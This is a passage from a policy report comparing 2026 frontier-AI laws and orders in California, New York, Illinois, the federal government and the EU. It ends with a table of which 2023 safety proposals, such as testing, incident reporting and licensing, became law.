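### Volunteers in Sacramento and Washington

California returned to outside assessment in September 2026, this time making it voluntary. SB 813 establishes "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems and sets requirements for their expertise, methods and independence, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The Government Operations Agency directs the scheme, which starts in January 2027. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

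The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* describes these organisations as able to judge whether a system goes beyond minimum legal requirements. They could therefore examine the models themselves, which the Illinois auditors don't have to do. The scheme is voluntary, and companies with the most to hide are the least likely to take part. It may still help by creating more qualified auditors, since California delayed compulsory audits until 2030 because they were scarce.

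The federal government has also relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit software flaws. The decision alarmed officials and helped change the White House's position, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and invited companies to give the government access to their most capable models before release (JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*).

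The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order* reports that the period for this review fell from 90 days in an earlier version to 30 in the final one, and that industry leaders had reportedly pressed for 14. The order's section on voluntary testing states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The testing arrangement is sensible because the government knows things about cyberattacks that companies don't. But a developer can refuse to take part, or take part and release the model anyway.

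The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the same weakness, because nobody can enforce it in court. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

Congress has not replaced or stopped the state laws. In 2025 it failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. At the end of November 2026 Amodei was still asking for a federal law that would bind every company.

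California's SB 53 and the engrossed Illinois bill both provide for federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and California can let companies follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's. The Illinois bill lets a company follow federal rules in place of all of the state's, but only if the federal rules require outside audits at least about as strict as the bill's.

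Britain has no comparable statute. Its 2023 guidance covered testing in more detail than any of the American state laws, but the government had no frontier AI bill before Parliament in the autumn of 2026.

### How much the 2023 papers influenced the laws

The papers and the laws contain similar ideas, but legislators could have found them elsewhere. The evidence of influence is strongest for the EU's Code of Practice, which requires companies to examine both capabilities and propensities. Bengio, who co-wrote the Shevlane paper, and Anderljung both held official roles in drafting the code. Their involvement is much stronger evidence than similarity alone, though other people also drafted it.

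Article 55 is harder to trace to the papers. In May 2023, Schuett and colleagues already reported that the AI Act would probably cover developers of general-purpose systems. The debate in Brussels had begun before the main proposals appeared, so the papers may have shaped the details or drawn on the same discussion.

The shared figure of 10²⁶, which all three state laws also use, suggests a link but does not prove one, because anyone looking for a round number just above the largest models of 2023 could have chosen it. The order's emphasis on red-teaming also had another obvious source, the White House commitments of July 2023.

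The documented link between the 2023 proposals and the state laws runs through California's working group and the companies' own practices. The findings at the start of SB 53 cite the group and its report but no academic paper. They also describe frontier AI frameworks as an existing industry best practice that not all developers follow consistently enough. The legislature therefore required developers to write a type of document that companies had invented for themselves. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill (California Legislature's *SB 53*).

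Those documents were linked to the 2023 papers mainly through people, so the papers probably influenced California's law only indirectly, and nobody can tell from the statute how different it would have been without them. New York copied California's finding about industry practice almost word for word, and Illinois reused the main definitions. Because both states borrowed from California, the agreement among the three laws is weak evidence that their legislators reached the same conclusion independently.

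### Which proposals became law

| Proposal in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test frontier models for dangerous properties | Required in the EU; in the US states, only as far as a company's framework promises |
| Publish risk assessments | Summaries required in California, then in New York from 2027 and Illinois from 2028 |
| Report serious incidents to the authorities | Required in the EU and California, with New York and Illinois to follow |
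| Protect whistleblowers | Required in California, and in Illinois from 2027 |
| Have outsiders evaluate models | Not required by the US states, though large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part |
| License development or deployment | Not adopted; New York and Illinois require only registration |
| Approve large training runs | Not adopted |
| Set a minimum testing period | Not in these statutes; the federal review before release is voluntary |
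| Ban the release of models that fail | Not in these statutes; the EU can order a company to withdraw a model |

Legislators mostly adopted the proposals that produce information, and even then they left developers a lot of discretion. In California, a developer may publish its test results at the moment it releases the model, which gives outsiders no time to object before release. Shevlane and colleagues had wanted companies to share their risk assessments earlier so that outsiders would have that time.

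None of these laws requires a developer to get a regulator's permission to train a model or let its own staff use it. The state laws come closest to regulating what happens before release, because they require reports on internal use. A developer must assess the risks of that use if its framework says so. Amodei proposed a compulsory wait before internal use, which would go considerably further than any law in force.

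A ban on releasing dangerous models came closer to adoption than licensing did, since the California and New York legislatures both passed one. Both bans used the standard of "unreasonable risk" rather than a test score. A court could then have considered the safeguards and the quality of the tests as well as the results, but a developer couldn't have known in advance exactly how much risk was prohibited. Governor Newsom vetoed California's ban, and Governor Hochul negotiated the removal of New York's before it took effect.
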